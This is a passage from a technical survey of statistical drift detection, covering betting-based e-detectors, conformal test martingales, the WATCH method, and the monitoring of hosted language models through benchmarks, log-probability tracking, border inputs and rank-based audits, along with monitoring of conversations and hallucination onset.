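The operator can instead bet against a pass rate predicted from earlier results, rather than the fixed 80%. In the table, the prediction would be 40% after a failure and 90% after a pass. This is a form of whitening, and the false alarm guarantee then depends on the prediction model being right.

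### What heavy tails require

For scores between 0 and 1 with a baseline mean of m, the payoff 1 + λ(m − x) is valid for any λ from 0 to 1/(1 − m). Latency and token counts have no such range, and how much difficulty this causes depends on whether the metric drifts up or down.

To detect a rise in a metric that can't be negative, even one with no upper limit, the operator can multiply the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ(x − m) after each observation, with λ between 0 and 1/m. Suppose replies average at most 400 tokens and the gambler risks a tenth of the wealth on each one, so λ = 0.1/400. A reply of 5,000 tokens multiplies the wealth by 2.15, and one of 32,000 tokens multiplies it by 8.9. Such replies can contribute to a false alarm, but they can't be frequent enough to break the guarantee while the average stays at or below 400.

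Detecting a fall is much harder. The payoff becomes 1 + λ(400 − x), and a very long reply would make it negative unless λ is tiny. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, λ can be at most 1/31,600. Even if every reply became empty, an e-SR detector that started from zero would need about 207 requests to reach a threshold of 1,000.

Without any upper limit, no detector can both guarantee a false alarm rate and detect drift. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) shows what is detectable when readings are independent. It considers detectors that keep the chance of a false alarm in the first n readings below n/γ, for every n, and have an ARL of at least γ. Such a detector can find every drift of interest, with a delay proportional to log γ, if and only if there is a countable list of events, each involving a fixed number of readings,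 such that every drifted distribution makes at least one event on the list more likely than any baseline distribution does.

In the pass/fail example, the event "the next item fails" is enough, because its probability is 30% after the drift and at most 20% before. Suppose instead that the baseline allows any distribution of reply lengths with a mean of at least 400 tokens. No event is enough to detect a fall to a mean of 300, because a baseline process could produce the same replies as the drifted one, except for an enormous reply one time in a trillion that keeps its mean at 400. Any fixed number of readings would almost certainly look the same under both.

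This result requires the limit on early false alarms. Ramdas constructs an example in which no betting strategy can make steady gains after the change, yet a detector with an ARL of at least γ finds the change within two readings on average. The detector can do this only by concentrating its false alarms near the start.

Bets can also be valid when the readings' moments are bounded, even if the readings themselves are not. Shin and colleagues list bets for data with only two or three finite moments, some of them related to the Catoni-style estimates described earlier. They also list bets that remain valid when an adversary corrupts a known fraction of the readings. An operator can also clip the readings before betting and use the mean of the clipped values as the baseline.

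### Conformal test martingales

Conformal test martingales don't require a baseline mean or limits on the tails. They bet against exchangeability, the assumption that order doesn't matter:

1. Give each new case a score for how unusual it is, such as the size of a model's prediction error.
2. Calculate its p-value, the share of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as large. Break ties at random.
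3. Bet on the p-value. One common payoff is 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε = −1 bets on small p-values, ε = 1 bets on large ones and ε = 0 makes no bet.

*Betting on Moments* (2026) explains that if the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the gambler can't expect a profit. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) points out that, by Ville's inequality, an alarm threshold of 100 keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%. Heavy tails don't matter because a p-value depends only on a score's rank. The payoff above multiplies the wealth by at most 1.5 per reading, so a gambler who starts with one dollar needs at least 12 readings to reach 100.

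These gamblers also lose money before the change. A gambler who always bets on small p-values typically has less than a billionth of a dollar left after 500 readings. Practical strategies lose money more slowly because they move it between bets and leave some unstaked. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) describes conformal versions of CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts, which limit how often false alarms occur instead of the chance of ever having one. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) presents software that starts new bets over time and still limits the chance of ever having a false alarm, provided each p-value is valid given the earlier ones.

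The comparison set accumulates drifted readings, so they gradually come to look normal. If the change comes after 500 readings, then by reading 1,000 half of the set comes from after the change.

Autocorrelated data aren't exchangeable, so a conformal martingale can grow without any drift. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2021) demonstrated this in *Conformal testing* with streams of zeros and ones in which each value repeated the previous one with a fixed probability. The process never changed, and both values were equally common throughout. The table shows the best possible growth in log wealth. Their most efficient martingale nearly matched it in streams of 10,000 observations.

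| Chance of repeating the last value | Growth per observation | Observations needed to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.020 | 229 |
| 90% | 0.368 | 13 |

That martingale was designed for these streams. The Simple Jumper, a general-purpose strategy that moves money between bets on small and large p-values, did poorly on them. It profits when p-values stay low or high long enough to recover the money lost by switching. Long cycles in a metric are therefore more likely than short runs to make it raise false alarms. So a low false alarm rate on one autocorrelated stream doesn't guarantee a low rate on another stream or with another betting strategy.

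For classifiers, dependence in the order of the class labels is easier to handle than other kinds. The label-conditional martingales in *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) compare each case only with earlier cases that have the same correct label, so they can detect a change in what each class looks like even when the classes arrive in long runs.

### Weighting for harmless shifts in WATCH

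An ordinary conformal martingale raises an alarm for any change in the data, including a harmless change in who uses the system. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses weighted p-values to avoid this. Suppose a hospital's patients were half young and half old during the baseline period, but 80% of new patients are young. WATCH gives each young patient in the baseline a weight of 1.6 and each old one 0.4, so the baseline matches the new mix. If the relationship between patients' characteristics and outcomes hasn't changed, the weighted p-values are again evenly spread.

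WATCH runs two martingales. One monitors only the inputs. When it detects a shift, a classifier starts learning the weights by distinguishing old inputs from new ones. The other martingale monitors prediction errors through the weighted p-values. An alarm from the error monitor alone suggests that the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed. If both raise alarms, the new inputs are probably too different from the baseline for weighting to work.

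A shift that WATCH can adjust for can still reduce accuracy. If the model is worse at predicting outcomes for older patients and more of them arrive, its average error rises, but correctly weighted p-values stay evenly spread. The system widens its prediction intervals instead of raising an alarm. An operator who cares about average accuracy needs to monitor it separately.

Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people in medical expenditure data after 500 of 3,000 test cases. The ordinary martingale raised an unnecessary alarm, since the prediction intervals still contained at least the intended 90% of outcomes. The weighted martingale did not. In a second experiment, they brightened images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs. The weighted martingale raised no alarm for mild or moderate brightening but did for the most severe.

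They also measured detection delays for changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. The comparison methods, from Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), track how often prediction intervals miss the outcome. The table gives average delays over 200 runs. The first pair of methods limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm to 1%, and the second pair has a target ARL of 20,000.

| Dataset | WATCH, 1% limit | Miss rate, 1% limit | WATCH, ARL 20,000 | Miss rate, ARL 20,000 |
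|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH detected the change three to five times faster under the stricter limit. With the ARL target, it was clearly faster only on the superconductor data. Weighting made almost no difference to these detection delays because the inputs hadn't shifted. The medical test cases were random samples, so that experiment doesn't show what autocorrelation would do.

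Early versions of the paper stated that weighted p-values were independent whenever the weights were correct, but a counterexample with three observations disproves this. The corrected theorem also requires that each new case not depend on the order of the earlier ones, which excludes most autocorrelated streams.

WATCH's software also departs from the theorem by freezing the comparison set once it starts adapting, whereas the proof compares each case with all earlier ones. If the frozen set happens to contain unusually small errors, all later p-values tend to be too small. With 1,000 cases in the set, this bias is very unlikely to make WATCH's bets profitable, but with 50 cases, a bias of about one standard deviation would let them break even.

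### When the baseline is unknown

Ordinary e-detectors need to know which values count as normal. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) removes this requirement. For a score between 0 and 1, the detector runs a separate e-SR calculation against every possible constant mean and takes the smallest result. It raises an alarm when that result is large enough, which means there is strong evidence against even the best-fitting constant mean. The detector responds to both rises and falls in the mean, and the ARL guarantee is unchanged.

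If the change comes late enough, not knowing the baseline has little effect on the delay, which approaches log(ARL) divided by the growth rate of the best bet against the old mean. An early change can be impossible to detect, because a stream that changes at the start looks the same as one that never changes. A version that limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm adds a delay proportional to the logarithm of the time before the change. The exact algorithm keeps a bet for every possible starting time, so ten times as many readings take about 100 times as much computation.

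The main results assume independent readings, but an appendix covers streams of passes and failures in which each result depends on the previous one. There, "no change" means that the probability of a pass after a pass stays constant, as does the probability of a pass after a failure. The example with a correlation of 0.5 fits this case, so the detector would keep its guarantee even if the operator knew neither probability. It would lose the guarantee if results also depended on those further back or on the day of the week.

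### A comparison of drift detectors

*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) compares a new monitor with several established detectors. One test trains two classifiers to distinguish recent data from reference data, one using only the inputs and the other also using the correct answers. If the answers don't improve the classification, the relationship between inputs and answers probably hasn't changed. The standard version repeats this test on each block of data, while a betting version turns the difference between the two classifiers into payoffs.

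The tests used four kinds of streams, each with 20,000 cases and ten random repetitions. In the SEA and STAGGER streams, the rule that determines the correct answer changed after 10,000 cases. The change moved a threshold in SEA and replaced a logical rule in STAGGER. In the third kind only the inputs shifted, and in the fourth nothing changed. The table shows results at default settings, including those for Oda's reimplementation of WATCH.

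| Detector | Runs with false alarms | Drifts missed | Delay when detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% of SEA drifts | 56–5,320 |
| Page–Hinkley | 13% | 5% | 90–690 |
| DDM | 65% | 5% | 21–660 |
| WATCH | 20% | 60% of SEA drifts | 34–5,506 |
| Oda's monitor, repeated tests | 0% | 0% | 500–1,650 |

Neither the betting version nor the repeated tests raised a false alarm, and the betting version's delay was 20% longer. The experiment therefore measures how much delay the guarantee adds, but not whether it prevents false alarms. Forty runs without a false alarm are also consistent with a true rate of up to about 9%. The added delay is uncertain too, because a figure in the same paper shows the betting version's delay on clear drifts as 1.8 to 2.6 times that of repeated testing.

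The benefit is clearer for borderline drifts. Repeated tests reached a verdict in 63% of those runs, but those verdicts split almost evenly between "the rule changed" and "only the inputs changed". The betting version usually kept collecting data instead of reaching a verdict.

WATCH was much faster than Oda's monitor on the clearest changes, detecting the STAGGER drifts within 34 to 51 cases, but its false alarms were harder to control. Oda raised WATCH's threshold until it gave no alarms on a set of drift-free streams, but it still gave alarms on two of five new ones. The streams varied in the kind of drift, not in autocorrelation or tail weight, so the ranking could differ for a metric such as latency.

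The guarantee for Oda's betting version holds only until the first alarm, after which the monitor resets. To limit the chance of any false alarm over the monitor's lifetime, the operator must divide the permitted probability among all future restarts, so each restart needs a higher threshold than the one before.

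## Detecting changes in benchmark scores and hosted language models

Users of a hosted language model can detect a change only from its replies. Repeating a benchmark shows whether the replies have become worse, but it requires many graded tasks. Short probes are much cheaper and can reveal smaller changes, but they don't measure quality. A model can change while keeping the same name. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, notes that OpenAI had made five major updates to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT since its launch.

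### How many tasks a daily benchmark needs

If a model passes 80% of tasks, a daily score on n independent tasks has a standard deviation of 40/√n points. The table gives the number of tasks needed each day. The middle columns are for the one-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5, which gives a false alarm about once every two and a half years. The last column is for a test with the same false alarm rate that uses only one day's score.

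| Drop | Detected in about 10 days | In about 4 days | On the same day, 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 25 | 100 | 380 |
| 4 points | 100 | 400 | 1,530 |
| 2 points | 400 | 1,600 | 6,100 |
| 1 point | 1,600 | 6,400 | 24,500 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many tasks. Detecting a four-point drop on the same day takes 15 times as much grading as detecting it in ten days, because the operator has to grade 1,530 tasks every day whether or not anything has changed. If the pass rate is near 50%, all these task counts are about 1.6 times as large.

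### Errors that every score shares

The table applies when errors are independent from one day to the next. Using the same tasks every day keeps their difficulty constant but adds an error that all the scores share. Suppose an update makes a model fail 4% of all tasks, and that it always passed those tasks before. A fixed set of 50 tasks has a 13% chance of containing none of them, in which case rerunning the set will never reveal the drop. The set has a 14% chance of containing at least four, which would make the drop look at least twice its true size. Drawing new tasks every day avoids this shared error but makes the scores noisier.

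Updating the grading model also affects every score at once. If the new grader rejects 5% of the answers that the old one accepted, a pass rate of 80% falls to 76% even though the tested model hasn't changed. The operator can check for this by regrading a fixed set of old answers after each update.

Changes to the software that runs the tasks can also look like model drift. The changelog of Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a coding benchmark, records a fix in February 2026 to the way it counted some models' tokens. A monitor of token use could have flagged that fix as drift. Running a frozen open-weight model alongside the hosted one helps to distinguish a change in the hosted model from a fault in the tasks, grader or software, because such a fault will usually move both scores.

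### Public trackers

The first section mentioned a daily tracker of Anthropic's Claude Code. MarginLab started it after Anthropic published an incident report in September 2025, according to Feedbagel. The tracker runs 50 tasks a day through the same command-line program that customers use. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change must reach 13.8 points to be significant at the 5% level with 50 tasks, 4.8 points with 350 and 2.3 points with 1,400.

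A real drop of exactly that size would be significant only about half the time. Daily tests at the 5% level would also give about 18 false alarms a year. With a pass rate near 50%, a CUSUM on the same daily scores could detect a four-point drop in about 25 days, with only one false alarm every two and a half years.

Brown, in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, plots daily pass rates as candlesticks, like share prices. The body of each candlestick runs from the previous day's score to the current one. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation 1.4 times that of a single score, so this display exaggerates random movements.

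### What providers missed

Providers have far more data than outside trackers, but they too have been slow to find faults. The dates in the table come from two Anthropic reports, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026).

| Fault | Began | First fix | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
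| Stray foreign characters and syntax errors | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Compiler bug sometimes dropped the likeliest token | 25–26 August 2025 | 4 September | 9–10 |
| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code lost earlier reasoning after a pause | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| A length limit in the prompt hurt coding | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

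Users began complaining about Claude in early August 2025, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from ordinary variation and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its benchmarks didn't detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations.

Problems like the routing fault are hard to detect from an average. The fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Even if all of those had failed, a pass rate of 80% would have fallen by only 0.6 points, and a CUSUM would have needed about 3,900 tasks a day to detect the drop within ten days. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests.

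The damage was also uneven, because a user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too. If all of a tracker's requests on a given day went to the same server, a fault affecting 0.8% of requests would affect every task in about one daily run in 125 and none in the others, so the tasks in a run would be far from independent.

The 2026 faults reached users for other reasons. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort deliberately, after internal tests showed only a slight loss of quality, and reversed the change when users objected. The lost reasoning affected only sessions idle for over an hour, which a benchmark that runs without pauses would never produce. The length limit passed several weeks of testing before a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop. If that means a fall from 80% to 77%, detecting it with 80% probability at the 5% significance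 level takes about 2,900 independent tasks per version.

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its coding agent, in October 2025. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that neither the team's own use nor its main product metrics had shown a problem. The team found no single large cause, but it did find several small ones:

- Some older hardware performed slightly worse. The team found it by testing each type of hardware separately and by relating user retention to the hardware that served each request.
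- Codex summarises long conversations to save space, and repeated summaries reduced its accuracy. A growing share of sessions used them.
- A sampling bug made replies switch language in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

The investigation missed at least one fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* traces it to a release on 1 October 2025. Fitch reported the cause 99 days after that release: programs that Codex started no longer received the same environment settings as the user's own shell. Fitch notes that there were no obvious error messages and that the fault appeared only in release builds on certain systems, so tests of a development build would have missed it.

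### Log-probability tracking

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and request one token of output. Some providers also return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, partly because the other requests that a server is processing affect the arithmetic. The method therefore compares averages:

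1. Collect an equal number of replies from two periods.
2. If a token is missing from a reply's list, give it the lowest log probability on that list.
3. Average each token's log probability within each period.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all tokens. The result is the test statistic.
5. Shuffle the replies between the periods many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a statistic at least as large.

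The researchers tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small models. Some had extra training, while others had missing weights or added noise. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that an altered model gives a larger statistic than an unaltered one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes an earlier method that compares the text of whole replies.

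| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| *Model Equality Testing* | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so tracking's clearest advantage is its lower price. Tracking was also much better at detecting the smallest changes, including a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights far less. The costs are based on one round of sampling an hour at GPT-4.1 prices. The tests used ten replies from each period, so collecting a new set at that rate takes ten hours.

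Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, for a combined 42.8 years. Hourly tests at a 5% significance level would have produced roughly 19,000 false alarms in about 375,000 tests. They used a stricter rule, comparing the latest 24 replies with the previous 24 every hour. They reported a change if the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its average over 100 recent values.

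Dividing by the recent standard deviation accounts for endpoints that are always noisy, but it adapts slowly when the noise changes. Successive comparisons share most of their replies, so 100 hourly values contain only about two comparisons that don't overlap. The history used to calculate the standard deviation also has to end before the replies being compared. A shift enters the statistic gradually over 24 hours, and if those values counted towards the standard deviation, even a noise-free shift could exceed the limit only in its first three hours.

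The rule flagged 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Its false alarm rate is unknown. If the noise were normal, a deviation of 12 standard deviations would be practically impossible. With the cubic-tailed distribution used earlier, about 46 of 375,000 tests would reach it by chance. That estimate is probably too high, because averaging 24 replies makes the tail lighter and the statistic must also exceed 1.0. The researchers asked several providers about earlier suspected changes, but none confirmed a specific one. They suggest CUSUM as a possible improvement.

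The method works only on endpoints that return log probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so. In September 2025, OpenAI also began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, which makes each probe more expensive.

### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that needs only the output text. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token.

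A simplified example with two tokens shows why these prompts are so sensitive. A model assigns each token a score. If the scores differ by g, the model picks the higher-scoring token with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)),

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. Each reply then provides information about small changes in g equal to p(1 − p)/T². At a tie, this is 1/(4T²), which grows without limit as T approaches zero. If one token is clearly ahead, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than T², so the information vanishes. At a temperature of 0.01, moving a tied pair apart by just 0.05 raises p from 50% to 99.3%. At a temperature of 1, it raises p only to 51.2%.

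At temperature zero, a model should always choose the most likely token, but rounding and varying server loads can change which of two nearly tied tokens it picks. B3IT finds prompts where this happens, called border inputs, by sending thousands of very short inputs three times each and keeping those that produce more than one first token. It records 50 replies to each of five border inputs as a baseline, then sends each input three more times at every check.

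The simplest test reports a change if any token appears in one set of replies but not in the other. This test is unreliable with only three new replies. If two tokens are equally likely, all three replies will match 25% of the time, causing a false alarm, and at least one of five prompts will give a false alarm 76% of the time. The experiments therefore use the total variation distance, averaged over the five prompts. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new token frequencies.

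B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 on altered versions of nine models, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. *Model Equality Testing* scored 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT's AUC was 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning.

The researchers searched for border inputs on 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts on each, and on 78% after trying 2,000 and allowing some models to reason first. The monitoring experiment covered 53 endpoints from an earlier list, with one check a day for 23 days. At those endpoints' prices, hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

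To handle repeated testing and temporary noise, they counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. One odd day couldn't cause a false alarm, but confirming a change took at least four days. The rule probably misses subtle changes, because an even two-way tie that collapses to one token gives a distance of exactly 0.5. Slow changes in server load are harder to rule out, since they could alter how a tie breaks without any change to the model.

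Eight endpoints counted as changed under this rule. One case has a public explanation. Together AI's changelog shows that on 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a different model.

An operator should also keep the temperature constant. For many providers, border inputs behaved differently at a temperature of exactly zero than at temperatures just above zero. *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* calls this difference a mystery.

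### Comparing replies with a local copy

A dishonest provider could recognise repeated one-letter probes and send them to the original model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, avoid this by using ordinary user questions. Their method requires an authentic copy of the model on the auditor's own computer, so it works only for open-weight models:

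1. Send each of 100 questions once to the provider and 100 times to the local copy.
2. Score each reply by how far down the local model's list of likely tokens its words were. The score is the average logarithm of those positions.
3. For each question, find the rank of the provider's score among the 100 local scores, as a fraction between 0 and 1.
4. Test whether the 100 fractions are spread evenly, as they should be if the models are the same.

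The last step uses the Cramér–von Mises test. With the n fractions sorted as r_(1), …, r_(n), its statistic is

1/(12n) + Σ ( (2i − 1)/(2n) − r_(i) )²,

and the method reports a difference if the p-value is below 5%.

In simulations, the provider replaced the model for a share of requests ranging from 0% to 100%. The table gives the detection rate averaged over those shares. A test that raised alarms at random 5% of the time would score 0.05.

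| Replacement | Average detection rate |
|---|---|
| Hidden prompt that removes safeguards | 0.86–0.90 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.39–0.64 |
| Weights compressed to 8 bits | 0.05–0.13 |

The test had essentially no ability to detect 8-bit compression in two of the three models. It did find differences at live providers, where Llama-3.2-3B failed the test in 96% of trials at Nebius and 99% at Novita.

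The method doesn't correct for repeated testing, so running it daily at the 5% level would give about 18 false alarms a year. Hardware differences can add more. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same Llama model on two types of graphics processor, the test flagged a difference in 9.4% of trials. Comparing every reply with a fixed local copy keeps the baseline from drifting, but it doesn't remove noise on the provider's side. An operator who uses new questions each day could limit false alarms over the whole monitoring period by betting on the ranks, as conformal test martingales do with p-values, but the local copy would first have to reproduce the provider's normal hardware effects.

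### From a detected change to a harmful one

These probes detect any systematic difference in the outputs they examine, even a harmless one. In one of the 37 changes found by log-probability tracking, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which probably reflects a superficial change to the tokeniser. Zhu and colleagues found that a text-based test rejected one provider's Mistral model in every trial because its replies lacked a leading space. Restoring the space reduced the rejection rate to 21%.

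Quality can also decline without a probe detecting it. The Claude Code faults of 2026 didn't affect the API, the interface other programs use to reach the model, so a probe sent there would have missed them. A one-token probe can miss a change that affects only the length of replies.

A cheap probe is therefore a sensible way to decide when to run a benchmark. After an alarm, about 650 tasks give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the score from 80% to 76% at the 5% significance level, if the operator already has a precise baseline for the same kind of tasks. The operator has to collect this baseline in advance because the old model may no longer be available after the alarm.

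*ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, a 2026 position paper, proposes something similar for research that relies on hosted models. Authors would publish a small set of checks, such as whether the model still refuses certain requests or produces valid tool calls, along with the model version and a script to rerun them. Because these checks test behaviour that matters to a study's results, a failure is easier to interpret than a shift in the probabilities after "x".

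### Changes across successive models

Some changes develop over several model releases. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, its models' use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, according to The Deep Feed (2026). OpenAI eventually traced this to a training reward for a "Nerdy" personality. By GPT-5.4, that personality accounted for 2.5% of traffic but 66.7% of the mentions, a rate about 78 times that in the rest of the traffic. Monitoring each personality separately would have given a much stronger signal than monitoring all traffic together.

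OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* shows that overall use of the word "goblin" fell when the company retired a model personality that often used it in March 2026. Use rose again with GPT-5.5, which had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. The earlier fall came from a change in the mix of traffic, so it didn't show that the next model would not overuse the word.

Tracking general capability is harder because models soon reach the top of most benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They model the score of model m on benchmark b as

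σ( α_b (C_m − D_b) ),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Overlaps between the sets of benchmarks that different models have taken link all the scores together. Epoch AI, the research group behind the study, also applies the method to continuously updated data in its Epoch Capabilities Index.

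On this scale, the best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year. To detect an acceleration, the researchers fit two straight lines that meet at an estimated breakpoint, and raise an alarm if the second is sufficiently steeper than the first. In simulations with moderate noise, they detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months when all models accelerated. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

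The detector also raised false alarms in an average of 38% of simulated cases with no acceleration, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. At the average rate, if there were a 20% chance that a real acceleration had occurred and the detector never missed one, about 60% of alarms would still be false.

One likely reason is that the second line is short. If four new models arrive at equal intervals over three months and their estimated capabilities have independent errors of 0.1 units, the slope has a standard error of about 0.54 units a year, so doubling the trend would change the slope by only about one standard error. Searching for the best breakpoint adds to the problem, just as searching over change times raises the generalised likelihood ratio. Setting the slope threshold by simulation could bring false alarms down to 5%, but detection would then take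 longer than two to three months.

In the historical data, the method placed a breakpoint in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95 and just below the researchers' threshold of 2. Ho and colleagues note that this result agrees with a 2025 analysis by Kwa and colleagues, in which the doubling time for the length of tasks that models could complete fell from seven months to four. Both analyses cover many of the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent datasets would be.

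## Monitoring conversations, agents and prediction models in use

Unlike someone running a benchmark, the operator of a system in use doesn't choose the tasks and often learns late, or never, whether an output was right. Xie suggests reducing each completed interaction to a score, such as a measure of reliability, and running a detector on the stream of scores. Researchers have tried this on conversations, single tokens, groups of agents, a recommender and clinical models. Few of them checked the scores for autocorrelation or heavy tails, which limits how far their false alarm figures can be trusted.

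### Conversations that decline from the first turn

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) examines whether a long conversation lowers a model's accuracy, and whether a monitor could warn of this without access to the correct answers. One experiment used 48 maths problems, which the user revealed piece by piece over four to nine turns. Three models attempted them with and without their own earlier replies in the context. Keeping the replies lowered GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 90% to 69% and Mistral-7B's from 35% to 6%. Llama-4 Scout's fell from 96% to 85%, but this drop was not statistically significant.

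A longer experiment used 100-turn dialogues in which the model had to track information, such as stock in several warehouses, and answer a question at every turn. Each of three models went through 30 dialogues, 12 with constant difficulty and 18 in which the difficulty changed on a schedule. With the full conversation in context, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions never became harder. When a program replaced the conversation with an exact summary of the current state, accuracy after turn 20 averaged 65% to 71%.

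The signals that need no correct answers hardly reacted. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's averages with the full conversation.

| Signal | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency (agreement between repeated answers) | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence (no contradictions between steps) | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability (similarity of repeated replies) | 0.94 | 0.98 |

A model that has the wrong stock count can keep reasoning coherently from it and will give much the same wrong answer each time.

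Şenol ran five standard detectors, including CUSUM, Page–Hinkley and ADWIN, on moving averages of such signals. For the maths problems, Şenol replayed completed sessions, switching partway from the condition without earlier replies to the one with them. Şenol set the thresholds on 2,000 shuffled streams, allowing a 5% chance of any false alarm. The best configuration detected the switch in 6.7% of streams, barely more often than it would have raised an alarm without a switch.

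Shuffling removes autocorrelation, but that matters little here because the replay also put separate problems in random order. In live traffic, where similar problems tend to arrive together, the same thresholds could cause far more false alarms.

The long dialogues had no clean baseline period, because accuracy declined from the first turn even in the dialogues of constant difficulty, which should have served as null streams. For accuracy, most configurations had no threshold that kept false alarms to 5%. For the other signals, the detectors caught at most 11% of the scheduled changes within 33 turns.

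### Removing the background decline

When the exact summary replaced the conversation, only the scheduled changes in difficulty remained. Şenol developed detection rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. A CUSUM on accuracy caught 6 of 18 changes in the Llama dialogues and 1 of 18 in the Gemma dialogues. A rule based on coherence raised alarms in 11 of the 18 cases for Llama and 16 of the 18 for Gemma, but also in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 dialogues without a change.

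The monitor's design was part of the problem. It averaged 20 turns and ignored the first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. Şenol later tried a CUSUM on single turns, with turns 1 to 30 as the baseline. On accuracy, it caught 13 to 15 of the 18 changes in each model, but it also gave false alarms in 3 of the 12 unchanged Llama dialogues. On coherence, it caught 5 to 8, usually later than on accuracy. Twelve unchanged dialogues are too few to establish a 5% false alarm rate, since even a detector with no alarms in 12 could have a true rate of up to 22%.

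A single conversation also contains too few answers. Suppose a detector averages the last 20 answers from each of m conversations, the baseline accuracy is p0, and a drop of size d lowers it to p1. At a 5% false alarm level, a single check has an 80% chance of detecting the drop if

d ≥ ( 1.64·√(p0(1 − p0)) + 0.84·√(p1(1 − p1)) ) / √(20m).

The table compares this limit with Şenol's simulations of the actual detectors, which checked repeatedly and had 33 turns to respond. Baseline accuracy is 80%.

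| Conversations averaged | Smallest detectable drop, one check | Smallest detectable drop, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 points | about 50 points |
| 6 | 10 points | 20 points |
| 18 | 5 points | 10 points |

Şenol averaged conversations at the same turn number, which suits detecting a decline as conversations get longer. To detect a model update, an operator would group answers by date instead. The formula assumes that answers are independent. Positive autocorrelation would raise all the formula's limits, but Şenol did not measure it. Heavy tails matter less here because every signal lies between 0 and 1.

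### Detecting a hallucination as it begins

Drift can also happen within one reply. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, treats the first hallucinated token as the change point. The data come from RAGTruth, a collection of model replies in which people marked the unsupported passages. Of the 2,700 test replies, 943 contain such a passage. Each hallucinated token has a 91% chance of being followed by another, so a passage lasts about 11 tokens on average.

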